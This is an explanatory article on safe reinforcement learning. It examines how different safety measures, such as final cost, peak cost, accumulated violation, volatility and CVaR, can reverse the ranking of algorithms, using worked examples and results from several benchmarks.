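# When safety measures rank the same algorithms differently

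## What a safety comparison measures, and how its ranking can reverse

Safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies systems that learn by trial and error under a limit on how much harm they may do. In much of its literature, researchers train the same simulated robot or car with several algorithms and publish a table from which a reader can pick the safer one. As their measure of safety, some report the average harm done by the finished system, others the worst moment of training or the harm in the worst few trials. Algorithm A can be safer than algorithm B by one measure and less safe by another, which is called a *ranking reversal*. Nobody can then say which algorithm is safer without first deciding which measure counts.

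### Policies, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule (now usually a neural network) that outputs an action for the current situation. The environment, in most research a simulator, then produces a new situation and a number called the *reward*. This cycle repeats until the task ends or time runs out, which completes an *episode*. The sum of an episode's rewards is the *return*. Training adjusts the policy over millions of steps to increase the expected return.

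Safe reinforcement learning uses a second number alongside reward, the *cost*, which a designer attaches to whatever the robot should avoid. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used collection of tasks with such costs. In the Goal task, a robot drives to one target after another and incurs cost when it enters areas called hazards. Other tasks add pillars, which incur cost on contact, and fragile vases, which the robot should neither touch nor move. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs cost when it runs too fast.

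*Episode cost* is the sum of the costs in one episode, and lower is safer. The *budget* is the episode cost that the safety constraint allows. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the settings common for these tasks. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, each step above the speed limit costs 1, every other step costs 0, and the budget is 25. A robot therefore uses up the budget if it speeds for 25 steps, or 2.5 per cent of a full-length episode.

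The formal name for this arrangement is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next, a reward function, a cost function, a distribution of starting situations and the budget $d$. ("Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken.) The problem is then

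$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ its expected return and $J_C$ its expected episode cost. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this framework as the main formalism for research on safe exploration, and most of the field adopted it.

The inequality limits only the average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the budget. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy with 90 episodes at cost 0 and 10 at cost 100 has a mean cost of 10, well inside the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The inequality also limits only the cost of the final policy, not of the policies that came before it in training. This matters little in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. But Ray and colleagues thought simulators could not capture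 things like human behaviour well enough, so they expected training to move into the real world, where a robot's early mistakes could hurt people.

Many standard algorithms also ignore how cost is distributed across episodes. Those with "Lagrangian" in their name maximise return minus a multiplier times the amount by which mean cost exceeds the budget, and they raise the multiplier while the mean is too high. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this update depends only on the mean. Two policies with equal mean cost produce the same correction, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few episodes.

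### Three axes along which cost varies

A *run* is one complete training of an algorithm from one seed, a random starting number. During a run, researchers save the state of the system at intervals. They can evaluate each saved state, or *checkpoint*, by letting its policy play some episodes. The *final cost* is the mean episode cost of the last checkpoint.

Suppose somebody trains an algorithm five times, saves ten checkpoints in each run and plays 100 episodes with each checkpoint. That makes 5,000 episode costs, and a results table has room for perhaps one or two numbers per algorithm. The 5,000 costs vary for quite different reasons:

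- between episodes of one fixed policy, because the layout of the arena, the starting position and any randomness in the policy differ from episode to episode;
- over training time, because training keeps changing the policy, for better or worse;
- between runs, because another seed can lead the same algorithm to another policy.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) drew up this division in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and defined a measure of spread and a measure of risk for each axis. The measure of spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which ignores extreme values. The measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of only the worst outcomes. For cost, CVaR at 0.1 is the mean of the highest 10 per cent of costs.

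They then applied the measures to well-known algorithms and found that an algorithm could do well on some and poorly on others. On simulated locomotion tasks, with 30 runs per algorithm and task, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both did rather poorly on the measures taken afterwards, across repeated episodes of the finished policy. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow clearly beat IQN in median performance, while IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These results concern reward, so they do not show that safety costs vary in the same way, but the same division of measures can be applied to cost unchanged. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses this division, scoring the training of network-defence agents by spread over time, spread across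 runs and risk across episodes of the fixed policy.

A safety measure reduces the 5,000 costs to one number. Final cost discards nine out of ten checkpoints and averages the costs from the rest. *Peak cost* averages the costs over episodes at each checkpoint, then takes the highest of those averages during the run. CVaR of the final policy averages the costs of the ten worst of the 100 episodes at the last checkpoint.

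The reported peak also depends on whether the runs are averaged before or after taking the peak. Suppose one run has mean costs of 60 and then 20, and another has 20 and then 60. Averaging the runs first gives a flat curve with a peak of 40, although neither run had a mean cost of 40. Taking each run's peak first and then averaging gives 60, which both runs reached. Either figure could be described as "peak cost, averaged over runs".

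### An invented example

Two made-up algorithms, A and B, show how easily a ranking can reverse. Each has one run with five evaluations, and the budget is 25. A's mean costs are 60, 20, 20, 20 and 20. B's mean cost is 30 in all five.

| Measure over training | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 20 | 30 | A |
| Average over the five evaluations | 28 | 30 | A |
| Evaluations over budget | 1 | 5 | A |
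| Peak cost | 60 | 30 | B |
| Standard deviation of the five costs | 16 | 0 | B |
| Interquartile range of the five costs | 0 | 0 | tie |

A's standard deviation could be misread as evidence that A is erratic. A's average cost is 28, so its first cost is 32 above the average and the other four are each 8 below it. The squared deviations are 1,024 and four 64s, their mean is 256, and the square root is 16. Most of that comes from the opening 60. A improved once, by a lot, and then stayed at 20. Calling this volatility counts an improvement as a fault, which is why Chan and colleagues remove the trend from a training curve before they measure its spread. The interquartile range has the opposite problem, because it ignores the bad start. Four of A's five costs are 20, so both quartiles are 20 (with the usual linear interpolation) and the range is 0.

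B's standard deviation of 0 deserves no more credit. B is over budget by the same amount at every evaluation, and nothing in the example suggests that it would improve.

Even two measures that sound alike can rank the algorithms differently. A has the lower average cost over training, 28 against B's 30. But B has the lower total cost above the budget, 25 against A's 35. B exceeds the budget by 5 at each evaluation, while all of A's excess comes at the start. This second ranking therefore depends on how long the researcher trains. If training continues and neither algorithm changes, B's total equals A's after seven evaluations and exceeds it at the eighth.

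So far each evaluation has been a single mean. Now suppose we run each final policy for 100 episodes. A's cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10, while B's cost is 30 in every episode.

| Measure of the final policy | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 30 | A |
| Share of episodes over budget | 10% | 100% | A |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 200 | 30 | B |

The means match the last evaluations above, so A satisfies the constraint and B violates it. But each of A's ten worst episodes has a cost of eight times the budget, and none of B's comes close. Whether a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten is worse than 30 in every episode depends on what the cost measures. If it counts seconds spent slightly above a speed limit, A looks like the better policy. If a cost of 200 means that the robot spent a fifth of the episode pressed against a person, few people would choose A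 for its lower mean.

More data would not settle this, because the figures in the example are exact by construction and the ranking of A and B still reverses. The reversal would disappear only if one algorithm *dominated* the other, meaning it was at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one.

### Why rankings reverse

Published rankings can disagree for three reasons: the measures quantify different things, the estimates are noisy, or the test conditions differ. A reader who sees two tables disagree needs to know which reason applies, because more runs will reduce noise but won't resolve a disagreement like the one between A and B.

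A constraint on expected total cost is only one way to define safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven. The other six are a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, a limit on the probability of ever entering one, a limit on the expected cost at each step, and three constraints that must hold with probability 1, over the whole episode or at every step. In the example, A meets the expected-total constraint and B doesn't, but both fail if every episode must stay within 25. With a limit of 30, both meet the expected-total constraint, but only B stays within the limit in every episode.

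Some of these formulations are mathematically related but can still rank policies differently. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe situation can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. Suppose one policy takes 100 unsafe steps in 1 per cent of its episodes, and another takes a single unsafe step in half of its episodes. The second policy is safer by the expected number of unsafe steps per episode (0.5 against 1), but the first is safer by the probability of any unsafe step (1 per cent against 50 per cent).

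The same choice arises within a single episode. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a simulated patient's blood lactate against a threshold of 4.0 mmol/L and reports four measures: the share of time below the threshold, the total time at or above it, the peak, and the excess added up over time. A short severe spike is worse than a long mild elevation by peak but better by time above the threshold. If treatment length is fixed, the share of time below the threshold and the total time at or above it always give the same ranking, because each determines the other, so the four measures amount to three.

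When each step is recorded only as a violation or not, the peak value is 1 for any run with at least one violation, so it barely distinguishes between algorithms. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines its peak measure as the highest violation rate in any window of 1,000 steps. This measure depends on the window length, because a shorter window would reward a different kind of behaviour.

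Real algorithms show the pattern of A and B. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming compared CPO, which limits each policy update so that expected cost stays near the constraint, with a Lagrangian method, TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO had a lower mean cost (19 against 47) but a worse tail (a CVaR at 0.1 of 139 against 110). This is weaker evidence about the algorithms than it appears, because each figure averages only three runs and the order in the tail could be luck. CPO's return was also only 2.9, against 25.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so its lower mean cost came from a policy that made little progress on the task. A robot that stands still rarely hits anything, so a safety ranking that ignores return will sometimes favor inactive policies.

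An algorithm can exceed its safety budget during training and still finish within it, as *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows. *CRAX* is a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors, which makes many runs practical. It tracked four algorithms through training on a task in which a humanoid must walk forward below a speed limit. All four finished within the budget of 25, so a table of final costs would show only that they all complied. But three had exceeded the budget along the way, one of them by more than 25 on average over training. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded it but barely learned the task.

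**Noise.** Every measure in a published table is estimated from a limited number of episodes and runs, so estimation error alone can reverse a ranking. In the example, if A's policy truly has a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 200, a hundred episodes will contain ten bad ones on average, but about one time in 25 they will contain 16 or more. With 16, A's measured mean is 32, and B appears safer on the mean as well. Variation between runs adds to this error and tends to be larger. When Tomilin and colleagues plotted their algorithms with three runs each, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so the order of the methods was unclear.

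**Test conditions.** Two comparisons that use the same measure can rank algorithms differently if they test them under different conditions. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares a standard Lagrangian algorithm with a version that also uses signals from a vision-language model, in a driving simulator with three difficulty levels. The added signals raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent on the easy level but lowered it from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent on the hard level. On the medium level the rates were 26.0 and 28.0 per cent, a difference that variation between runs could explain.

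In a milder case from the CRAX results, two Lagrangian methods that adjust the multiplier differently, PPOLag and PPOPID, swap ranks when the difficulty changes. At the lowest difficulty, PPOPID finished within budget on all eight tasks and PPOLag on seven. One level up, PPOLag finished within budget on all eight and PPOPID on only four. Tomilin and colleagues also made most of the tasks they adapted from Safety-Gymnasium harder, and they warn that scores on the two versions are not comparable even where the task names match.

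Difficulty is the most visible of these conditions, but there are others. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate the last checkpoint, draw a new layout for every episode, and have the policy always take its average action instead of sampling one at random. A study that samples actions or reuses a handful of layouts measures a somewhat different quantity under the same name.

The causes can also occur together, as they do in the driving study. Its easy level has three runs per method and its hard level has ten, so the surprising result on the easy level rests on the least data. On the hard level, 28.6 per cent of the episodes with the added signals had zero cost and almost no return, against 5.2 per cent for the standard algorithm. These idle episodes came mostly from two of the ten runs, so part of the apparent safety gain may come from two runs in which the car hardly drove.

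## Scoring the course of training: last, best and worst checkpoints, total harm and volatility

A researcher who evaluates a run at intervals gets a curve of costs and must reduce it to one or two numbers before comparing algorithms. The table lists eleven ways to do this. $c_k$ is the mean episode cost at evaluation $k$ of $K$, and $d$ is the budget. Some measures use individual training steps instead. For these, $z_t$ is the cost of step $t$ of $T$, and $v_t$ is 1 if that step is unsafe and 0 if not. A lower value is safer or steadier on every measure.

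| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final cost | $c_K$ |
| Late average | mean of the last $m$ values of $c_k$ |
| Best-checkpoint score | $\min_k c_k$ |
| Peak cost | $\max_k c_k$ |
| Cost rate | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ |
| Accumulated violation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max(c_k-d,\,0)$ |
| Violation frequency | share of evaluations with $c_k>d$ |
| Peak rolling violation rate | highest mean of $v_t$ in any window of $w$ consecutive steps |
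| Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) | longest unbroken series of steps with $v_t=1$ in an episode, averaged over episodes |
| Detrended interquartile range | interquartile range of $c_k-c_{k-1}$ within a sliding window |
| Drawdown, adapted to cost | $c_k-\min_{j\le k}c_j$ |

Some researchers record costs during the episodes on which the algorithm trains, while the policy still tries random actions. Others pause training and run separate test episodes, often with the randomness switched off. Test episodes describe the policy that somebody might deploy, but only the training episodes contain the harm that training caused. Chan and colleagues therefore measured the course of training from the training episodes and the finished policy from the last checkpoint.

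### Which checkpoint to score

Final cost depends on when training stops. Suppose one run's mean cost cycles through 25, 15, 25 and 35 while another's stays at 24. If training stops when the cost is 15, the cycling run looks safer. If it stops two evaluations later, when the cost is 35, the same run looks less safe, although the algorithm's behavior hasn't changed. The average of the last four checkpoints is 25 in both cases, because four evaluations cover a full cycle. The average of the last two still changes, from 20 to 30.

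An average over the last few checkpoints describes the late stage of training, but it may not describe any policy that a user could run. If the last five checkpoints have costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, their average is 20, while the final policy has a cost of 60.

The cycling run's best-checkpoint score of 15 is a fair description if the user evaluates all the checkpoints and keeps the safest. But the agent at the safest checkpoint may barely move, so a sensible selection rule also has to consider return, for example by choosing the highest return among checkpoints within budget.

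Even that rule can mislead. If every checkpoint of an algorithm has a true mean cost of 27, slightly over the budget of 25, and the evaluation error has a standard deviation of 5, each evaluation has a 34 per cent chance of giving a cost of 25 or less. With five evaluations, the chance that at least one checkpoint appears to meet the constraint is 88 per cent. With twenty it is practically certain, and the researcher can then report a policy as safe when its true cost is over budget.

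### Why extremes depend on how often one looks

The same thing happens to any measure that takes the highest or lowest of several noisy readings. Suppose $K$ readings share a true mean $\mu$ and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest reading is $\mu+\sigma m_K$, where

$$m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

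with $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The formula says that any of the $K$ readings may be the highest, and that the other $K-1$ must then lie below it. By symmetry, the lowest reading is on average $\sigma m_K$ below the mean.

The next table applies this to a policy that never changes and is exactly at a budget of 25. The reading error is again 5, as it would be for an average over 100 episodes if single episodes had a standard deviation of 50.

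| Evaluations | $m_K$ | Expected peak cost | Expected best-checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 30.8 | 19.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 34.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 40.2 | 9.8 |

So frequent evaluation makes the best-checkpoint score look better and raises the peak. If a researcher evaluates a new method twenty times and copies a rival's best score from a paper that evaluated it five times, the new method gains an advantage of about 3.5 cost units from the extra evaluations alone.

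Equal numbers of evaluations don't fully solve the problem, because some algorithms' scores are noisier than others. Suppose X has a true cost of 25 and a reading error of 2, while Y has a true cost of 27 and a reading error of 6. After twenty evaluations each, X's lowest score will be about 21.3 and Y's about 15.8, so Y looks safer by more than five units even though its true cost is higher. Peak cost instead makes Y look considerably worse than it is.

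This problem can be smaller in real training curves because the true cost usually changes during training. If one bad stretch is much worse than the rest, the peak mostly reflects that stretch. Infrequent evaluation has its own drawback, because it misses short spikes between evaluations. The practical remedy is to evaluate often, pick the extreme checkpoint, and measure it again with fresh episodes. The second measurement has no selection bias, although the truly worst (or best) checkpoint may have been a different one.

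### Two studies of task scores

How large are these effects in practice? Two recent studies give some idea, though both measured success at a task and not safety.

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of teaching household tasks to a simulated humanoid robot. Five of the learning methods had three runs each, with about 20 checkpoints per run and 100 test episodes per checkpoint. The main results average the last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance. The paper also reports results using each run's best checkpoint instead.

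On the task of moving a plate from one rack to another, ACT has the highest best-checkpoint score of the five methods, but Diffusion Policy has the highest late average. Both learn by imitating human demonstrations. The evidence for this reversal is weak. The late averages are 62 per cent for Diffusion Policy and 60 per cent for ACT, and the standard error of the first figure is 4 points. The best-checkpoint scores are no more reliable. At a success rate of 60 per cent, a score from 100 episodes has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the best of twenty equally good checkpoints would score about 9 points too high if the errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 random seeds for every checkpoint, which probably makes the errors correlated and the inflation smaller.

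The inflation also differs between methods. On average, the best checkpoint beat the late average by 5.5 points for Diffusion Policy but by 13.6 for DEAS, a reinforcement learning method that trains on a fixed set of demonstrations. Reporting best checkpoints would have cut Diffusion Policy's lead over DEAS by about half.

Not all of that is noise. When the robot had to close a dishwasher, DEAS runs peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2. Chance errors in 100 independent episodes can't produce a gap of 70 points, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a real decline late in training. But every dishwasher episode begins from the same state, so the 100 episodes are closer to 100 repeats of one trial, and a small change in the policy could change the outcome of most of them at once.

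In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) handled checkpoints more carefully than most researchers. They trained their algorithm on a fixed dataset and scored the final checkpoint after a set number of updates. They also re-ran three recent rivals under the same rule, using the original code and settings, instead of copying published scores. On AntMaze, a group of tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates mazes, ReBRAC-v2 averaged 90.2 and its closest rival, FAC, averaged 85.3.

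That 4.9-point lead is smaller than the 5.5 points by which the choice of checkpoint changed the score of Diffusion Policy, the least affected method in BiGym 2.0. The tasks and evaluation schedules differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if one method had reported its best checkpoint and the other its last, a gap of this size would have been hard to interpret. The re-runs remove this problem for three baselines, but the table's other five were not re-run.

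Selecting settings creates the same bias as selecting checkpoints. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried roughly 600 configurations on six tasks, with one run per task, and kept the one with the best average. The search favoured a version that smooths the policy's weights over time before testing. But when they later switched the smoothing off in a controlled comparison, the average rose slightly, from 63.7 to 64.1. They used new seeds for the final scores, so a lucky run in the search could not also raise those scores.

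### Adding up the harm

Unlike the measures so far, cost rate counts all the harm done during a run, including harm within the budget. It also avoids a weakness of episode cost, which can fall just because episodes get shorter. A walking robot that falls over after 100 steps with a cost of 10 has a lower episode cost than one that walks for 1,000 steps with a cost of 20, even though its cost per step is five times as high.

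Cost rate does not account for what level of cost is acceptable. Accumulated violation counts only the excess over the budget, so costs of 0 and 24 count the same if both are within it. Because accumulated violation is an average, it also does not distinguish short, severe harm from long, mild harm. Exceeding the budget by 250 for a tenth of training gives the same score as exceeding it by 25 throughout.

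Violation frequency does not measure how far a run goes over budget. A run that is 1 unit over at all of its twenty evaluations has a frequency of 100 per cent and an accumulated violation of 1. A run that is 100 units over at one of its twenty evaluations has a frequency of 5 per cent and an accumulated violation of 5. Frequency also does not measure how quickly a run recovers, since five violations in a row and five isolated ones give the same frequency.

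Noise also biases these two measures, and the bias is worst for algorithms that hold the mean cost at the budget, as Lagrangian methods are designed to do. Suppose such a method succeeds perfectly, so that the true cost is always 25, and the reading error is again 5. Half the readings will be over budget, and the average measured excess will be $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2, though the true excess is zero. Unlike the inflation of a peak, this error doesn't grow with the number of evaluations. More episodes per evaluation reduce it.

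The remaining two measures concern how violations cluster. Suppose two episodes each have 25 unsafe steps, scattered singly in one and forming a single block in the other. Their episode costs are equal, but the longest series of consecutive unsafe steps is 1 in the first and 25 in the second. EMCC averages this length over episodes. It suits harms that get worse with duration, such as overheating or pressing against somebody. It is also brittle, because a single safe step in the middle of the block reduces the length from 25 to 12, and it doesn't count how many long series an episode had.

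Peak rolling violation rate uses a fixed window and so tolerates such interruptions. But because it is a maximum, it rises with the length of training. If every step independently has a 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, a window of 1,000 steps contains 25 unsafe ones on average. Over a million training steps, the worst window will typically contain about 46, a rate of 4.6 per cent, and longer training will raise the peak further. Comparing two algorithms' peaks therefore requires the same window and the same number of training steps.

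### What final costs missed in CRAX

The CRAX benchmark provides the most direct safety evidence on these measures. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. A simple rolling robot drives to goals, circles a point or pushes a block while avoiding hazards. A humanoid walks below a speed limit or under a low ceiling. A two-legged walker must step around hazard patches, a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, and a jointed arm must reach past obstacles.

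Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms, plus ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Training lasted 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per algorithm, and the final scores are averages over 128 episodes. All the experiments together take two weeks on one graphics processor. They estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would need close to a year.

They also measured the course of training for four of the algorithms at the lowest difficulty. PPOLag and PPOPID are the two Lagrangian methods from the previous section. P3O penalizes exceeding the budget and increases the penalty for as long as the violation lasts. FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy while keeping expected cost within bounds.

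Their violation measure is the accumulated violation from the table above, divided by the budget:

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is the mean episode cost after $t$ steps of training, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of the curve. A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the budget by half the budget, averaged over training. They pair this with reward efficiency, the average return over training divided by the best final return that any of the compared safe algorithms reached on the task. An algorithm that learns early scores close to 1, and one that catches up at the last moment scores lower.

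P3O learned fastest on average, with a mean reward efficiency of 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the most violation during training on five of the six tasks where any of the four algorithms exceeded the budget. The exception was Point Circle. None of the four exceeded the budget on the other two tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway.

P3O's settings may explain this. Its penalty coefficient starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.1 at each increase, so it takes 49 increases to reach 1. Early in training, the algorithm nearly ignores cost. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

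These are the figures for the speed-limited humanoid of the previous section, where all four algorithms finished within the budget:

| Humanoid Velocity, lowest difficulty | Final return | Final cost | Violation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes, less than PPOLag |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | none |

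An episode of this task lasts at most 2,000 steps, so a run of 500 million steps contains at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's excess cost adds up to more than 6 million units per run. This excess does no harm in a simulator, but it would be the most important fact about the algorithm if it were trained on a physical robot.

Of the two Lagrangian methods, PPOLag has the lower final cost, but PPOPID violated the constraint less during training. The ranking also reverses on Point Push, the block-pushing task, where the final costs are 17.6 for PPOLag and 19.9 for PPOPID. PPOPID's advantage during training is more convincing than PPOLag's advantage in final cost, since PPOPID violated less on every task where either method violated at all, and its designers built it to damp this kind of overshoot. The differences in final cost are small. With ten runs, the confidence intervals on Point Push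 typically extend about 30 per cent either side of the mean, so PPOLag's lower final cost there could easily be luck.

Tomilin and colleagues set the budget at 25 in every task, so they consider their violation scores directly comparable across tasks. The scores are comparable relative to the budget, but an episode lasts 200 steps in the reaching task and up to 2,000 in the velocity task. The same excess per episode can therefore mean ten times as much cost per step in the reaching task. I would rank algorithms within a task and be wary of averaging the scores over tasks.

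### Volatility

Lagrangian methods tend to swing around the budget because of the way they adjust their multiplier. After each batch of episodes the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(c-d)\big),$$

where $c$ is the measured mean cost and $\eta$ a step size. While cost is above the budget, $\lambda$ keeps growing. At the moment when cost finally falls to the budget, $\lambda$ is at its highest, so the policy goes on becoming more cautious and cost drops below the budget. Then $\lambda$ shrinks, caution fades and cost climbs again. PPOPID adds terms that react to the current excess and to how fast cost is changing, which lets it respond before the excess has piled up.

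Tomilin and colleagues recorded this oscillation in two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, one in CRAX and one in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained each on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, in ten runs of two million steps. Both reached a return of nearly 3,000, with costs oscillating around 25. The CRAX version overshot the budget less, and its return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps, compared with 1.9 million for OmniSafe. The two differ in contact physics, network sizes and how they handle extreme actions. Overshoot therefore depends partly on the implementation, and a ranking by accumulated violation may not carry over from one library to another even when the final results do.

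A measure of volatility has to separate swings from progress, as the example of algorithm A showed in the previous section. Chan and colleagues difference the curve, replacing each value with its change since the previous evaluation, and then take the interquartile range of those changes within a sliding window. A run that improves by the same amount each time scores 0.

Differencing removes slow swings in cost along with the trend. For example, two runs might both have an average cost of 25, with one jumping between 23 and 27 at every evaluation and the other drifting smoothly between 15 and 35 over a cycle of 50 evaluations. The jumping run's changes alternate between +4 and −4, so their interquartile range is 8. The drifting run never changes by more than about 1.3 between evaluations, and the interquartile range of its changes over a full cycle is about 1.8. By this measure the drifting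 run is more than four times as steady, although its cost covers five times the range and spends half its time over budget, by up to 10 units. A slow Lagrangian oscillation could produce the same pattern.

The evidence for differencing is also weaker than Chan and colleagues suggest. They argue that training curves resemble a random walk, in which shocks accumulate, and that differencing is the right correction for such curves. For curves that fluctuate around a steady trend, they say, it is better to fit the trend and subtract it. They applied a standard statistical test, whose null hypothesis is a random walk, to Atari training runs. The test rejected that hypothesis for 92 per cent of runs after differencing, as they had hoped, but also for 72 per cent before differencing. Taken at face value, this means most of the curves were not random walks to begin with.

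Drawdown picks up slow swings. For reward, it is the drop from the highest level reached so far. For cost, it is the rise above the lowest level so far, which reaches 20 at worst for the drifting run and 4 for the jumping one. Chan and colleagues summarise a run's drawdowns by the mean of the worst ones (CVaR), and apply the same summary to the changes between neighbouring evaluations to capture sudden drops. Drawdown does not register high cost at the start of training, so a run that begins at a cost of 500 and improves steadily has a drawdown of zero throughout.

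Drawdown compares each value with the most favourable one so far, so it has the same bias as other extremes. Chan and colleagues warn that it is comparable only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency. They consider their other measures free of this bias, but that seems too optimistic for their measure of sudden drops. It divides each change by the time between evaluations, which is correct for smooth trends. But if the curve is flat and the changes are only measurement errors, the errors are just as large when evaluations are closer together, so halving the interval doubles the score. It is safer to keep the evaluation schedule identical for every measure of volatility.

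Chan and colleagues also divide each measure by the range of performance that the algorithm covered during training, because variability in reward tends to grow with reward. This step needs changing before anyone applies it to cost. An algorithm that was very unsafe at some point in training would have a wide range of cost, and dividing by that range would make its swings look small. For algorithm B of the previous section, whose cost was always 30, the range is zero, so the division is impossible. Dividing by the budget, as CRAX does for violations, avoids both problems.

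They tested five algorithms for controlling simulated robots and four for playing Atari games. The reliability ranking could change with the task as well as with the measure. For instance, SAC was at least as consistent between runs as its competitors in most of the robot tasks, but slightly less consistent on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Those rankings depend on how the researchers tuned the algorithms. For the robot tasks, Chan and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the settings with the best final performance, so none of the five algorithms was tuned for stability. The CRAX results have a similar limitation. In a separate sweep with three runs per setting, Tomilin and colleagues found that reducing how far each PPO update may move the policy raised PPOLag's return on Point Push from 25 to 81, while its final cost stayed at about 25. They report only final return and cost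 for that sweep, but such a large change in how the policy learns could well alter the violations during training, and therefore how PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rank on them.

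## Scoring the worst episodes and the worst runs

Each point on a training curve is usually the mean cost of several episodes. Value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which come from finance, describe the high-cost end of the distribution instead. Researchers apply them to the episodes of one finished policy or to a set of training runs, and these two uses can produce different rankings of the algorithms.

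### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) at 0.1 is the lowest cost that at least 90 per cent of episodes do not exceed, whereas CVaR at 0.1 is the mean of the worst 10 per cent. In symbols, let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the cost at quantile $u$, so that $F^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median. For a tail share $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=F^{-1}(1-\alpha),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

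Tetteh and Fleming estimate CVaR at 0.1 from 100 test episodes. They add up the cost of each episode, sort the 100 totals from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(100)}$, and average the last ten:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)}.$$

Policy A from the first section has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other ten. Its VaR at 0.1 is 0, because 90 per cent of its episodes have no cost, while its CVaR is 200. If the ten bad episodes had a cost of 1,000 each, the VaR would still be 0, because VaR depends on where the tail begins and not on how far it extends.

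Averaging A's ten highest costs gives its CVaR correctly. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR, but A's VaR is 0 and none of its costs are lower. The shorthand therefore averages every cost and gives 20, the ordinary mean.

VaR and CVaR can also rank real policies in opposite orders. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared an expert policy with two algorithms that learn by imitating it, GAIL and the paper's own RAIL. Cost is the negative of the task reward, so lower is better. On a walking task, the expert had a better VaR than GAIL (−5,403 against −5,314) but a worse CVaR (−2,311 against −3,359). The expert evidently walked well in most episodes and very badly in a few. On two other tasks out of five, the expert had a better VaR than RAIL but a worse CVaR. Each policy was run for only 50 episodes, so each CVaR is an average of five, and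 one or two extra falls could have changed the order.

CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same share, so a policy whose CVaR at 0.1 is within the budget of 25 keeps at least 90 per cent of its episodes within that budget. Tetteh and Fleming call such a policy *tail-safe*, although some episodes may still exceed the budget.

Papers differ in which end of the distribution they average. Chan and colleagues measure reward, where low values are bad, so their CVaR is the mean of the lowest outcomes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* follows the same convention, defining CVaR as expected performance in the worst share of cases. If episode costs are fed into software written for reward without reversing their sign, the result is the mean of the safest 10 per cent.

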